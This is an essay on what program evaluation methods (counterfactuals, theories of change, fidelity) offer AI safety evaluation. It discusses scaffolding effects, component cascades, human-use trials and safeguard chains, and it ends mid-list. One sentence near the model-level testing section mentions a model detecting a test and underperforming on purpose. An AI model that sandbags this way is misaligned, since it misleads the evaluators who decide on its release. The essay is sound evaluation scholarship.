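# What program evaluation science offers to AI safety evaluation practice

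## Program evaluation and AI safety evaluation in outline

Program evaluation is the systematic study of whether an intervention works, how it works and for whom. Governments, charities and health services use it to judge programs such as job-training schemes, road-safety campaigns and school breakfast clubs. AI safety evaluation is a younger practice in which developers, government institutes and outside researchers test AI models for the harm they could do or help others do. Both supply evidence for decisions, but program evaluators study an activity together with the people who deliver and receive it, while AI safety evaluators mostly study a model by itself.

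### What a program evaluator does

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, defines a program evaluation as a systematic study of how well a program is working and why. It adds that the US government has no standard definition of "program". A workable definition is a deliberate set of activities meant to change something for people, such as a vaccination drive, a speed limit, or a filter on a chatbot.

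Funnell and Rogers, in *The Essence of Program Theory*, explain the evaluator's work with an imaginary program, An Apple a Day, which gives each participant seven apples a week in the hope of keeping them healthy. The apples participants receive are the program's output, meaning whatever a program delivers. An outcome is a change that results, such as participants eating more fruit, taking in more vitamin C and, if all goes well, falling ill less often.

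Suppose (the figures are invented) that 60 of 100 participants are in good health after a year. Many of them would have been healthy without the apples, so the program's effect is not the full 60. Evaluators call what would have happened without the program the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it for the people who got apples, so evaluators must estimate it. Funnell and Rogers imagine a control group whose members go on a waiting list and get apples later if the program turns out to work. If 55 of 100 people on the waiting list are healthy after a year, and the two groups were alike at the start, the estimated effect is five more healthy people per hundred.

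If the two groups end up equally healthy, that doesn't show that apples do nothing for health, because the apples may have arrived unripe or not at all. This is implementation failure, meaning that the program was not delivered as its designers intended. If people ate good apples and their health did not improve, the idea behind the program was wrong, which evaluators call theory failure. Funnell and Rogers label the case in between, where the apples arrive but people don't eat them, engagement or adherence failure. Each failure needs a different remedy, and an evaluator who has measured only the apples sent out and people's health afterward can't tell which one occurred. Funnell and Rogers use the common name for such a study, a "black box" evaluation.

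To learn how a program produces its results, evaluators write down a theory of change, which lays out the causal steps from activity to result and the assumption behind each step. They then collect data on those steps, including data on fidelity, the degree to which people deliver and use the program as its designers specified.

HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the British government's central guidance on evaluation, describes three types of evaluation. A process evaluation studies how staff delivered an intervention, what went well or badly, and how the setting affected delivery. An impact evaluation estimates how far the intervention changed outcomes, compared with what would have happened without it. A value for money evaluation compares benefits with costs. HM Treasury holds that a full understanding of an intervention needs all three. It also holds that planning should begin before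 the intervention does, because a comparison group or a baseline measurement is hard to create afterwards.

GAO's *Program Evaluation* (2021) distinguishes evaluation from performance measurement, or monitoring, which is the continuous reporting of progress towards goals. In a program that gives out apples to improve health, a manager can use monitoring to learn how many apples went out last month and whether participants are healthier than before. The manager needs evaluation to learn whether the apples contributed to any improvement.

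### From social experiments to realist evaluation

Historians of program evaluation often start with Ralph Tyler's "Eight Year Study" of progressive schooling in the 1940s, according to *Roles for Theory in Contemporary Evaluation Practice* (2006). The field first grew rapidly in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s, when the federal government spent heavily on social programs and policymakers wanted to know what the spending had achieved.

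Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, complained that most reform programs ended without an interpretable evaluation. Campbell, a psychologist, wanted governments to treat reforms as experiments by trying them, learning whether they worked, and then keeping, changing or dropping them. The best design was a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the program and who serves as the comparison. Where that was impossible, he recommended quasi-experiments, which use some other comparison, such as a long run of yearly figures, along with a deliberate search for rival explanations.

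Campbell's main illustration shows how easily a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. After a record number of traffic deaths in Connecticut in 1955, Governor Abraham Ribicoff cracked down on speeding. Deaths fell from 324 to 284 in a year, and Ribicoff credited the program with saving 40 lives. Campbell set those two numbers in a series running from 1951 to 1959. Deaths had also swung up and down before the crackdown, and the fall in 1956 was only slightly larger than three other falls in the series. Ribicoff had also acted just after an exceptionally bad year, and such years tend to be followed by milder ones even without a crackdown. Dry weather or wider use of seat belts might have helped too. Campbell still concluded that the crackdown had done some good, and noted that deaths did not rise in any later year of the series, but the evidence did not support the claim that it had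 saved 40 lives.

A well-run experiment can establish whether a program had an effect without showing why. In the 1990s Weiss, in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, urged evaluators to study the theories of change behind programs. One of Weiss's examples is a job-training program for disadvantaged young people, which can succeed only if they hear about it, sign up, attend, learn the skills and look for work, and if employers then hire them and keep them on. The design also depends on the assumption that they are unemployed because they lack skills and work habits, but the cause may be a shortage of decent entry-level jobs. Weiss reported that even the best programs of this kind raised employment by perhaps 5 to 10 percent. An evaluator who has tracked each assumption can tell the sponsors which ones failed and why the benefit was smaller than they had hoped.

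In *Realist Evaluation*, Pawson and Tilley (2004) restated an approach they first set out in a 1997 book. They wanted evaluators to replace the question of whether a program works with "What works for whom in what circumstances and in what respects, and how?" They argued that most programs act through the decisions of the people they reach. Fluoride in the water supply protects anyone who swallows it, but people may follow, forget or resent a campaign for brushing twice a day, so its results will differ between groups.

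Pawson and Tilley criticized randomized trials, and realists and trialists have argued about them since. Bonell et al. reject the realists' case against experiments in social science but accept that evaluators need to find out how, why and for whom interventions work. Their position seems sounder, because researchers running a randomized trial can still interview participants or compare sites. Without some comparison group, evaluators may give a persuasive explanation of why a program worked when it did not.

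Health researchers encountered related problems through evidence-based medicine, the 1990s movement to ground treatment in the best available research. The movement produced many proven practices that clinicians did not take up. *An introduction to implementation science for the non-specialist* notes that such practices do not spread into routine care on their own. In *Welcome to Implementation Science*, Eccles and Mittman (2006) gave the resulting field its standard definition, the scientific study of methods to promote the systematic uptake of research findings into routine practice. Its researchers typically combine quantitative data with interviews and look for obstacles at several levels, from patients and clinicians to organizations and the policies around them.

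Program evaluation includes randomized trials, statistical work without randomization, and qualitative research such as interviews and observation. Evaluators choose among them according to what they need to know. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book Annex A* (2026), for example, lists randomized trials and realist evaluation in one catalogue of methods. Some people in AI have a narrower picture of the field. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for trials of AI's effects on people, describes program evaluation as often "much less rigorous" than a randomized trial and close to a simple before-and-after comparison. That may be true of some studies called program evaluations, but it does not fit the field, whose founding literature includes Campbell's attack on such comparisons. Four of the five principles behind the guidelines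 come from a framework that Campbell helped to write.

### How evaluators test AI for safety

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sorts AI safety evaluations into two groups. Model safety evaluations examine a model's outputs alone. Contextual safety evaluations examine how a model affects things outside it, such as what users do and decide.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Because every model gets the same questions, developers can compare models with one another and over time. Some specialized benchmarks cover hazardous subjects. CSET mentions GPQA and WMDP, which evaluators have used to test how well chatbots provide chemistry and biology information.

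In a dangerous-capability test, evaluators try to find the most a model can do on a task that matters for serious harm, such as breaking into computers or troubleshooting a virology experiment. To draw this out, they may give the model extra tools, surround it with software that lets it work through many steps, or train it further. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, distinguish these tests from propensity evaluations, which measure what a model tends to do by default, and from control evaluations, which measure whether safety measures hold when a model actively works against them. They also point out that a test can prove that a model has a capability, but no number of failed attempts can prove that it lacks one.

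Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system misbehave. Testers rephrase forbidden requests or invent cover stories, and developers then fix the weaknesses the testers find. CSET counts this as contextual evaluation because the testers play the part of hostile users. That classification is generous, since red-team exercises usually end as soon as harmful content appears, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes, and so don't show whether a user could have done anything with it. Reports on these exercises also rarely include a baseline for what motivated people could manage with an ordinary web search, which would provide the kind of comparison that the waiting list provides in An Apple a Day.

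In a human uplift study, researchers assign participants, usually at random, to work with or without access to an AI model and compare how the two groups perform on a task. CSET describes an early example, a RAND study of planning for biological attacks, in which participants' expertise mattered more to their success than access to a language model did. Organizations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK AI Safety Institute to help for people who intend harm, and OpenAI, in a 2024 report, to the improvement of one model version over another. Only the first two usages refer to people, so readers need to know which usage a claim of "low uplift" follows.

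Depending on the results of these tests, a developer may hold back a model or release it with added safeguards, which are measures to prevent or reduce harm, such as a filter, a human review step or a limit on who gets access. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Grey and Segerie describe how companies have written such decisions into policy as "evaluation gates", which allow development or release to proceed only after specified tests. Some regulators have begun to make parts of this practice a legal duty.

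### Model, system and workflow

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI model as a computer program, often created by learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. An AI system combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter, into an application that people can use. Program evaluators would want to study the wider workflow, meaning the sequence of human and machine steps in which someone requests an AI output, reads it, checks it and acts on it.

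Suppose a developer wants to keep people from using its chatbot to get help with biological weapons. The model turns a request into an answer. The system is the model plus its chat window and a filter that flags suspicious requests. The workflow also includes what happens after a flag, when an employee reads the conversation and judges whether it is dangerous, and someone suspends the account if it is. If the employee reads flags a week late, a dangerous user keeps access for that week, but the model's benchmark score and the filter's accuracy on test requests don't change.

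A model-level evaluation tests a model's outputs or behavior apart from the people, software and organization that will surround it in use. Examples include benchmarks, most dangerous-capability tests, and red teaming that stops at the first harmful answer. Uplift studies involve people, but in an arranged setting and rarely in the workflow where the model will be used.

Model-level evaluation is like testing apples for vitamin C in a laboratory. The test is useful because an apple without vitamin C cannot supply any, and a model that truly cannot design a pathogen cannot teach anyone else to. But a nutritionist with only the laboratory report would not know whether the apples reached anybody, whether people ate them, or whether those people were already getting vitamin C from oranges.

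Program evaluators have spent more than half a century on unknowns of that sort, and the two fields have begun to share methods. Alongside HM Treasury's *The Magenta Book*, the British government now publishes a guide to evaluating the impact of AI interventions. But the methods do not transfer automatically. Developers may update a model in the middle of a study, and researchers can measure only proxies for the gravest harms, since nobody will stage a biological attack to test a safeguard. Can the tools of program evaluation fill the gaps in AI safety tests under those conditions?

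## What tests of a model on its own leave out

A model-level evaluation can be accurate about the model and still be a poor guide to what happens once people use the model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) expresses the reason as a formula, B = f(M, S, C), in which the behavior of the deployed system (B) depends on the model's weights (M), the scaffolding (S) and the context (C). The weights are the numbers the model learned in training. The scaffolding is whatever developers build around the model, such as instructions, memory, search, tools and the screen the user sees. The context includes the users, their task and the people who oversee the work.

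The paper's example is a pair of medical advice systems that run on the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. A doctor would get quite different help from the two systems, but no test of the weights can tell them apart because the weights are identical. An evaluator can infer B from M only by holding S and C fixed or by assuming that they don't matter.

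Testing M alone therefore leaves four gaps, two in the scaffolding and two in the context:

1. **The tested model is not the deployed system.** Users meet the model inside a product, and the product may behave differently.
2. **Components interact.** Parts that each pass their own test can produce a bad result together.
3. **People change the result.** Users decide what to tell the model and what to do with its answer.
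4. **Review and authority are missing.** Few tests include anyone who checks an output, or any rule about who may act on it.

### Gap 1: The tested model is not the deployed system

Evaluators usually send benchmark questions directly to a model through an API, an interface for programs. Many products instead run the model inside a scaffold, which splits up tasks, calls tools or makes the model check its own work. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much this changes safety scores, using the February 2026 versions of six leading models and four benchmarks. The benchmarks tested for social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

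Each model answered the questions in four ways. In the direct condition it simply replied. In the ReAct condition it could reason in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator. In the critic condition a second copy of the model reviewed the draft answer for unsafe, biased or false content, and the first copy could then revise it. In the map-reduce condition the model broke the question into sub-questions, answered each separately and combined the results. Gringras preregistered the hypotheses and analyzed 60,112 responses.

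| Share of responses scored safe (%) | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, all four benchmarks | 75.9 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 68.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, sycophancy only | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
| Llama 4, sycophancy only | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 |

On average, ReAct and the critic changed the score by less than one percentage point, well inside the two-point margin that Gringras had set beforehand as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions (1 ÷ 0.073). Across the five models with usable sycophancy data, however, map-reduce barely changed the average, from 33.8 to 34.2 percent, because Claude Opus got much worse while Llama 4 got much better. That average would not help a company choose between those two models.

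Part of the map-reduce loss comes from the test format. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and splitting a question tends to remove the answer options. In a sample that Gringras traced, 75 of 150 incoming questions contained options, but only 8 of the 423 sub-questions did. When Gringras restored the options on a subset of bias and truthfulness questions, four of five models recovered 40 to 91 percent of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered none.

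Question format affected the results even without a scaffold that splits questions. In a separate experiment on matched questions, models gave non-sycophantic answers 33.7 percent of the time in multiple-choice form and 53.3 percent in open-ended form. Software checked the multiple-choice answers against a key, while an AI judge graded the open-ended ones, so the grading may explain part of the difference.

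These results show that a safety score applies to one combination of model, question format and scaffold, and that evaluators can't safely assume it holds for another. They don't show that scaffolds make models dangerous. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1 percent. Gringras used simple scaffolds rather than commercial products, and did not test for catastrophic risks. Leading developers already add scaffolds when they test for dangerous capabilities, as Gringras notes, so this gap is probably widest for the routine safety benchmarks they report at release.

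In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial product, the ChatGPT website, alongside the API for the same model, GPT-5.3 Instant. They put the same 401 questions to both, drawn from two benchmarks, BBQ (on social bias) and SafetyBench (on a range of safety topics). They asked every question three times with web search on and three times with it off, which gave 4,812 responses.

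With search off, the website was 2.8 points less accurate than the API on BBQ and 2.6 points less accurate on SafetyBench, though only the SafetyBench difference was statistically significant. Because models often vary from one run to the next, the team also compared repeated runs and found that the website and the API differed from each other more often than two runs of either one did. On SafetyBench with search off, answers differed 4.3 percent of the time between two API runs, 8.2 percent between two website runs, and 10.3 percent between an API run and a website run.

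The cited sources differed far more. With search on, only 4 percent of the web pages cited for a question appeared in both the website's and the API's responses. An evaluator who used the API could estimate the website's accuracy reasonably well but would know almost nothing about which sources its users were reading.

Encarnación and colleagues also found that refusals were inconsistent. Of the four questions that ever drew a refusal, three drew it in only one of three runs. They argue that a safeguard is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. That is true, but six refusals, all on a bias benchmark, are thin evidence about the safeguards that matter most. The study also covers only one company's product during a single week.

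### Gap 2: Components interact

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, explain why testing every component of a product separately would not close the first gap. Each component's output becomes another component's input, so effects can build up, weaken or cancel out along the way. They call this process a cascade.

Their example is a mental-health chatbot a company provides for its staff. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A company database adds the employee's recent messages about project deadlines and late-night work. An outside vendor's software then classifies the situation as a mental-health crisis. The company's server receives a crisis plan and passes it, with the background, to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply suited to a crisis. The employee's passing remark about stress has become a high-priority case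 with a formal report on file.

Perhaps no component malfunctioned. The database found the right messages, the vendor's software may have been tuned to be cautious, and the model responded sensibly to the plan it was given. A tester who gave the model crisis plans and graded its replies would have passed it. Neumann and Singh add that usually nobody can see the whole chain, because the vendor, the employer and the model's developer each control and observe only their own part. A test of the complete chatbot might reveal the needless report, but without records of each step, the testers could not tell which step caused it or who should fix it.

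The chatbot is imaginary and Neumann and Singh report no measurements, but the two studies described under Gap 1 do. One BBQ question describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book an Uber and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell, unless a longer version of the passage says which one it was. Gringras's critic condition added a reviewer to catch bias. Accuracy rose slightly, from 96.8 to 98.6 percent, on the questions without enough information, but fell from 84.9 to 67.9 percent on those whose passage contained the answer.

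A follow-up experiment suggests that the critic's instructions were the cause. Gringras varied the wording of the instructions but kept the number of steps in the chain the same. Mild instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than four points in every model. Under aggressive instructions to look for bias, the models answered "unknown" to 31.6 percent of the questions that had a clear answer, up from 9.4 percent without review.

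The ChatGPT audit shows why evaluators can't measure such effects one at a time and add them up. On SafetyBench, the API without search scored 88.5 percent. Moving to the website lowered the score by 2.6 points, and turning on search in the API lowered it by 7.9. Subtracting both drops gives an expected score of about 78 percent for the website with search (88.5 − 2.6 − 7.9), but Encarnación and colleagues measured 84.4 percent. An evaluator with only the separate figures could not have known that the combined score would be higher than expected.

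A component that works well with one model may do nothing for another. Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three models an instruction to state their assumptions, admit uncertainty and suggest ways to check the answer. Two coders rated the results from 0 to 2 without knowing which instructions the model had received. With the instruction, Claude Opus 4.7's average score rose from 0.42 as a plain chatbot to a perfect 2.00, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. The experiment had only 180 transcripts, but a difference that large should worry any company that plans to swap models and keep everything else the same.

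### Gap 3: People change the result

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared the medical knowledge in language models with what people get from using them. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

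The team then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website. Participants read a scenario, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions they had in mind. Each group supplied 600 responses.

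When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time. Participants who used the same models did so less than 34.5 percent and 44.2 percent of the time, respectively. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. Without the control group, a reader might have assumed that the models helped a little.

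The transcripts show that some of the knowledge was lost before the models gave any advice. In conversation with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out important information, and more of it came out later in only seven of those. The rest of the loss happened after the models gave advice. They suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

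The models also made errors. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Most medical benchmarks skip the stage in which a doctor questions the patient, because the people who write them have already gathered the facts and written them down. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's account alone agreed with the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

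Bean and colleagues checked whether two tests without human participants could have predicted their result. They scored the models on medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in some cases the models scored above 80 percent where participants using them scored below 20 percent. They also had a language model play the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people, and struggled with different scenarios. This suggests that simulating users may not close the gap between testing a model on its own and testing it with people.

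The trial has limits. Participants were paid £2.25 to imagine having symptoms, and people who are really ill may try harder or panic. The scoring gave credit for a single correct condition and didn't penalize wrong ones, which favors long lists, but participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Accuracy fell much less for choosing the right action than for naming conditions, and choosing the right action matters more for a patient's safety. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out what a patient has left unsaid, though Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will bring better results with real users. The trial's figures don't show how well today's chatbots would do, but evaluators still can't infer the benefit to users from a model's score on its own.

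### Gap 4: Review and authority are missing

In many organizations, other people see an AI output after the person who requested it. A supervisor may have to approve it, a rule may forbid certain actions, and someone may be able to shut the system off. An employee may review a chatbot's flagged conversations promptly and judge them correctly, but the safeguard still fails if only a manager can suspend an account and that manager is on leave.

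Vishwarupe and colleagues checked whether well-known benchmarks account for such arrangements. Two trained coders from outside the team read the documentation of 16 benchmarks and scored each from 0 to 2 on eight features of real use, including workflow and oversight realism. They had to record evidence for every score above 0, and they agreed on 120 of 128 scores.

| Score | What the benchmark includes | Benchmarks |
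|---|---|---|
| 0 | Isolated conversations or outputs, with no workflow, policy or oversight | 5 |
| 1 | Some workflow or tool use, but no substantial test of responsibility, review or policy | 10 |
| 2 | Policies, review, limits on authority or accountability that help decide what counts as success | 1 |

Only τ-bench scored a 2. It tests an AI agent that deals with simulated customers, uses a company's software and must follow the company's policies, for example by refusing a request and proposing an alternative. But the evidence the coders recorded is about policy rules and doesn't mention a human reviewer. The scoring guide awards a 2, the top score, for any one of the listed elements, so a benchmark can get it without any human review.

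Some of the scores of 1 also look generous. Arena-Hard and WildBench received a 1 because their questions came from real users, and MMLU-Pro received a 1 even though it is a multiple-choice exam.

Another feature, verification support, is whether a benchmark measures how well an output helps its user check it, for instance by pointing to sources or admitting uncertainty. An employee who has to approve hundreds of AI outputs depends heavily on such help. All 16 benchmarks scored 0 on this feature, so developers can't learn from them whether a model provides that help.

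The coding has weaknesses. Vishwarupe and colleagues based the workflow feature on their own earlier research, and they concede that a scoring guide from another field would give different results. They also chose benchmarks used to judge alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior fits what people want from it. The sample leaves out control evaluations, which often include some form of monitoring, so the finding applies to popular benchmarks and not to all AI safety testing. For those benchmarks the finding is hard to dispute, because a critic would need to find one that includes a reviewer.

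### The case for model-level tests

Studies with people are slow. Bean and colleagues took nearly eight weeks to collect their 2,400 responses and replaced 98 participants because the models failed to reply. They published in February 2026, about 16 months after they finished, and by then newer models had replaced the ones they tested. A developer can run a benchmark before anyone outside the company has access to a model, and again after every update. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that comparison between developers is important and call such benchmarks useful and often necessary, but they insist that benchmarks support only limited claims about a deployed system.

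Testing a product as its users see it also takes more work. To question ChatGPT through its website, Encarnación and colleagues had to automate web browsers and space out their requests, whereas a short program was enough for the API. If evaluators insisted on testing every product through its user interface, they would test far fewer products.

Tests without users can also search systematically for rare failures. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers used 60 cases written by clinicians and ran them under 16 sets of conditions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether friends had played down the symptoms. In 52 percent of the emergencies, the service recommended too little urgency, telling some patients with life-threatening conditions to get checked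 within a day or two. Its crisis messages for suicidal users appeared more often when the user had not described a specific method than when they had. Researchers watching real users could have discovered these problems only after the service had failed people in danger.

That examination covered a finished product, so it avoided part of Gap 1 while keeping most of the speed of a benchmark. The format effects that Gringras found could still have affected its results. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports a partial replication on other companies' models and newer OpenAI ones. The researchers sent some of the messages as a patient might write them, without forcing the models to choose between lettered options, and they attribute part of the measured failure to how the questions were asked.

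Model-level tests are also the best way to probe worst cases. A human uplift study shows what its volunteers achieved in the time they had, and a determined expert with months to work might achieve more. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, but they can test a model as intensively as they like. The results will understate the model's abilities if it detects the test and underperforms.

Tests of a model on its own are more informative when people are less involved with the system. If an agent works overnight and nobody reads its output before it takes effect, no reader can misunderstand it and no reviewer can catch a mistake. Gap 3 then largely closes, because the system lacks a reviewer just as the test does. Gaps 1 and 2 remain, because the agent still runs inside a scaffold with other components.

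The label "autonomous" can be misleading, however. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) notes that developers now report autonomous systems for primary and emergency care. These systems may work without a doctor, but a patient still has to describe the symptoms, and much of the difficulty in the trial by Bean and colleagues began at that step.

The case for testing a model on its own is strongest when its weights are public, because the developer no longer controls how the model is deployed. Users can leave out the filter, rewrite the instructions or train the model further, and no employee will read flagged conversations. There is no single workflow to evaluate, so the most useful thing to know before release is what the model can do once someone has removed every safeguard. Evaluators can learn that only by testing the model itself, including versions retrained to misbehave. They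 have to do this before release because nobody can recall the weights afterward.

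## Theories of change for safeguards

A developer that keeps control of its model can surround it with safeguards, but most of these work only as part of a sequence. For example, an employee has to read the flags that a filter raises. If the developer writes a theory of change for the whole sequence, it can see which links its tests cover and which it has only assumed.

### Working back from the harm

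The Center for Human Environments' *Theory of Change Technical Papers* (2003) recommend that a group first agree on the result it wants, then work backward through the outcomes that must come before it, and write down why each should lead to the next. For a safeguard, this means choosing the result before considering a technology such as a new classifier. Rogers (2014), in *Theory of Change*, a guide for UNICEF, puts an analysis of the problem and its causes before these steps, so that the program doesn't set out to solve the wrong problem.

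In an invented example, a company runs a chatbot, and some users write to it during a suicidal crisis. The safeguard is meant to reduce injury and death among those users. Fewer of them will come to harm if more of them talk to a trained counselor, which they will do only if they accept an offer of help. A reviewer at the company must recognize the crisis and make that offer. The reviewer must open the conversation while the user is still at risk, which will happen only if a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories, has flagged it.

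For each of these five links, the company writes down an assumption, an indicator it can measure, and a finding that would refute the assumption.

| Link | Assumption | Indicator | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crisis conversation leads to a flag | People in crisis write things the classifier can recognize | Share of crises it flags, in a random sample of conversations that clinicians have read | Clinicians find many crises with no telltale wording |
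| A flag leads to a timely review | A reviewer is free when the flag arrives | Share of flags that reviewers open within 15 minutes | Flags wait for hours even on fully staffed shifts |
| A timely review leads to the right action | A reviewer can judge the danger from the text alone | Agreement with a panel of clinicians | Trained reviewers still disagree with the panel about ordinary cases |
| The right action leads to acceptance | A person in crisis will take help from a stranger | Share of users who go on to talk to a counselor | Almost every user closes the chat when the offer appears |
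| Acceptance leads to less harm | Counseling lowers the danger | Users' condition some weeks later, next to that of similar users who had no counseling | The two groups fare equally badly |

The last column is the easiest to leave out, but without it the company will have figures to report and no way to discover that it was wrong. The company should fill it in before any results arrive. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) give similar advice in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* to people who test AI models for dangerous capabilities. They advise starting from the decision the test will inform and the threat that worries the decision-maker, and deciding at the design stage what level of capability counts as dangerous. People will disagree about the threshold in any case, but the disagreement does much less damage if it happens before anyone has seen the score.

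Data on every link can also change how evaluators interpret a success. In the apple program from *The Essence of Program Theory*, participants' health might improve without a rise in their vitamin C levels, which would mean that the apples worked in some other way. The chatbot company might likewise find that self-harm fell among users who received an offer, even though hardly any of them spoke to a counselor. The company would then be wrong about why its safeguard worked, and changes meant to improve the safeguard could easily ruin it.

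### Activities and responses

According to Rogers, a complete theory of change includes a theory of how the change comes about and a theory of how the program will trigger it. For instance, public officials may improve a service because they fear exposure, and a program can trigger that response by surveying the service and publishing the gaps it finds. The World Bank's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* similarly distinguishes a "theory of action", which connects a program's implementation to what it delivers, from a "theory of impact", which connects delivery to outcomes. Evaluators need both theories to tell implementation failure from theory failure.

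In the crisis example, the first three links describe what the company's software and staff do, while the fourth depends on what a frightened person does on seeing a message. A plan of activities might specify that a reviewer sends a crisis line number within 15 minutes, but it wouldn't explain why the number should help. The user may not have known whom to call, or it may matter more that another person noticed or that the interruption gave an impulse time to pass. Rogers raises a similar question about community meetings intended to reduce female genital mutilation. The meetings might work by informing people of the health risks, by changing what they believe their neighbors do, or by letting them share ideas for another ceremony to mark the start of adulthood.

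The company would build a different safeguard in each case. If users lack information, an automatic message is enough and the company doesn't need reviewers. If they need to feel that somebody noticed, automation would remove what makes the safeguard work. *The Essence of Program Theory* gives a similar example about food. If apples improve health through vitamin C, other fruit can replace them, but if the active ingredient is quercetin, a chemical in the skin, red onions may be the better substitute.

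Whether a safeguard against misuse works depends on how the people trying to get past it respond. A rule that bans an account after repeated suspicious requests is a plan of activities. The theory of change is that a banned user will give up, or at least lose a lot of time, and will not simply open another account.

### Finding the weak link

Once the company has a rate for each link, it can multiply them. The figures here are invented, like the rest of the example.

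| Step | Rate | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Users have crisis conversations (one each) | | 10,000 |
| The classifier flags the conversation | 90% | 9,000 |
| A reviewer opens the flag in time | 60% | 5,400 |
| The reviewer acts correctly | 80% | 4,320 |
| The user accepts help | 25% | 1,080 |

Only about one person in nine gets help, but a model-level evaluation would report the classifier's 90 percent, which sounds excellent. Suppose the company can afford only one improvement. Raising the classifier from 90 to 99 percent would bring the total helped to 1,188, a gain of 108 people, and even a perfect classifier would add only 120. Raising timely review from 60 to 90 percent would bring the total to 1,620, a gain of 540, because the process currently loses 3,600 people at the review step.

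Each rate covers only the cases that passed the previous step. The 80 percent is the share of correct actions among flags that a reviewer opened in time, not among all flags or all crises. If the company measured correctness over all 9,000 flags and counted every late one as an error, it would get 48 percent (4,320 ÷ 9,000). Multiplying that figure by the 60 percent would count the delays twice.

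The conditional rates can also shift when the company changes an earlier step. The extra 900 conversations that a better classifier catches are probably subtler, and reviewers may misjudge more of them. If reviewers acted correctly on only half, the gain would be about 68 people instead of 108 (900 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.25).

The 1,080 does not measure the safeguard's effect, because some of those people would have found help without the company, and the calculation leaves out the fifth link, whether counseling reduces harm. The company would also have to check that reviewers deliver each step, which is called fidelity measurement. But even with rough figures, a team preparing to spend a year on the classifier can see that it should look at the reviewers' schedule first.

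### Assumptions in AI work

In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) reviewed evaluations of an earlier generation of AI safeguards. These were tools for people developing AI systems, such as checklists, documentation templates and fairness-testing software. The researchers found 243 tools in a search in late 2022 and read 37 publications on 27 of them. Most of the evaluations tested usability. Only four publications directly discussed claims about effectiveness, meaning changes in how people develop AI or in the systems they produce.

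The typical participant worked alone with the tool on a practice task. At work, the same person would have had to persuade a manager that the task was worth the time and a team to act on the result. Berman and colleagues chose the 27 tools for variety rather than representativeness. They saw only public documents, so companies may have run better evaluations in private, but outsiders could not have used those evaluations to choose a tool.

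Berman and colleagues' remedy is a theory of change for each tool, which they illustrate with a template for documenting datasets. The theory is that if the people who create a dataset record its relevant characteristics, and if developers read the record before choosing the dataset, then developers will train models only on data that suits the task. A usability study tests part of the first condition, but it can't show whether developers skip the record, or read it and use the dataset anyway because they have no alternative. Berman and colleagues would like evaluators to test every such statement and, where they can't, to publish the assumption so that readers can judge whether it holds in their own workplace. They concede that the field lacks agreed measures for many of the steps.

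Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, make a similar demand of dangerous-capability tests and would give it legal force. Evaluators who run such tests list the ways a model could cause harm, design substitute tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, and see whether the model can do them. If it can't, they treat the model as safe to release. Barnett and Thiergart identify three assumptions behind that inference:

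- The evaluators have thought of every important route to harm.
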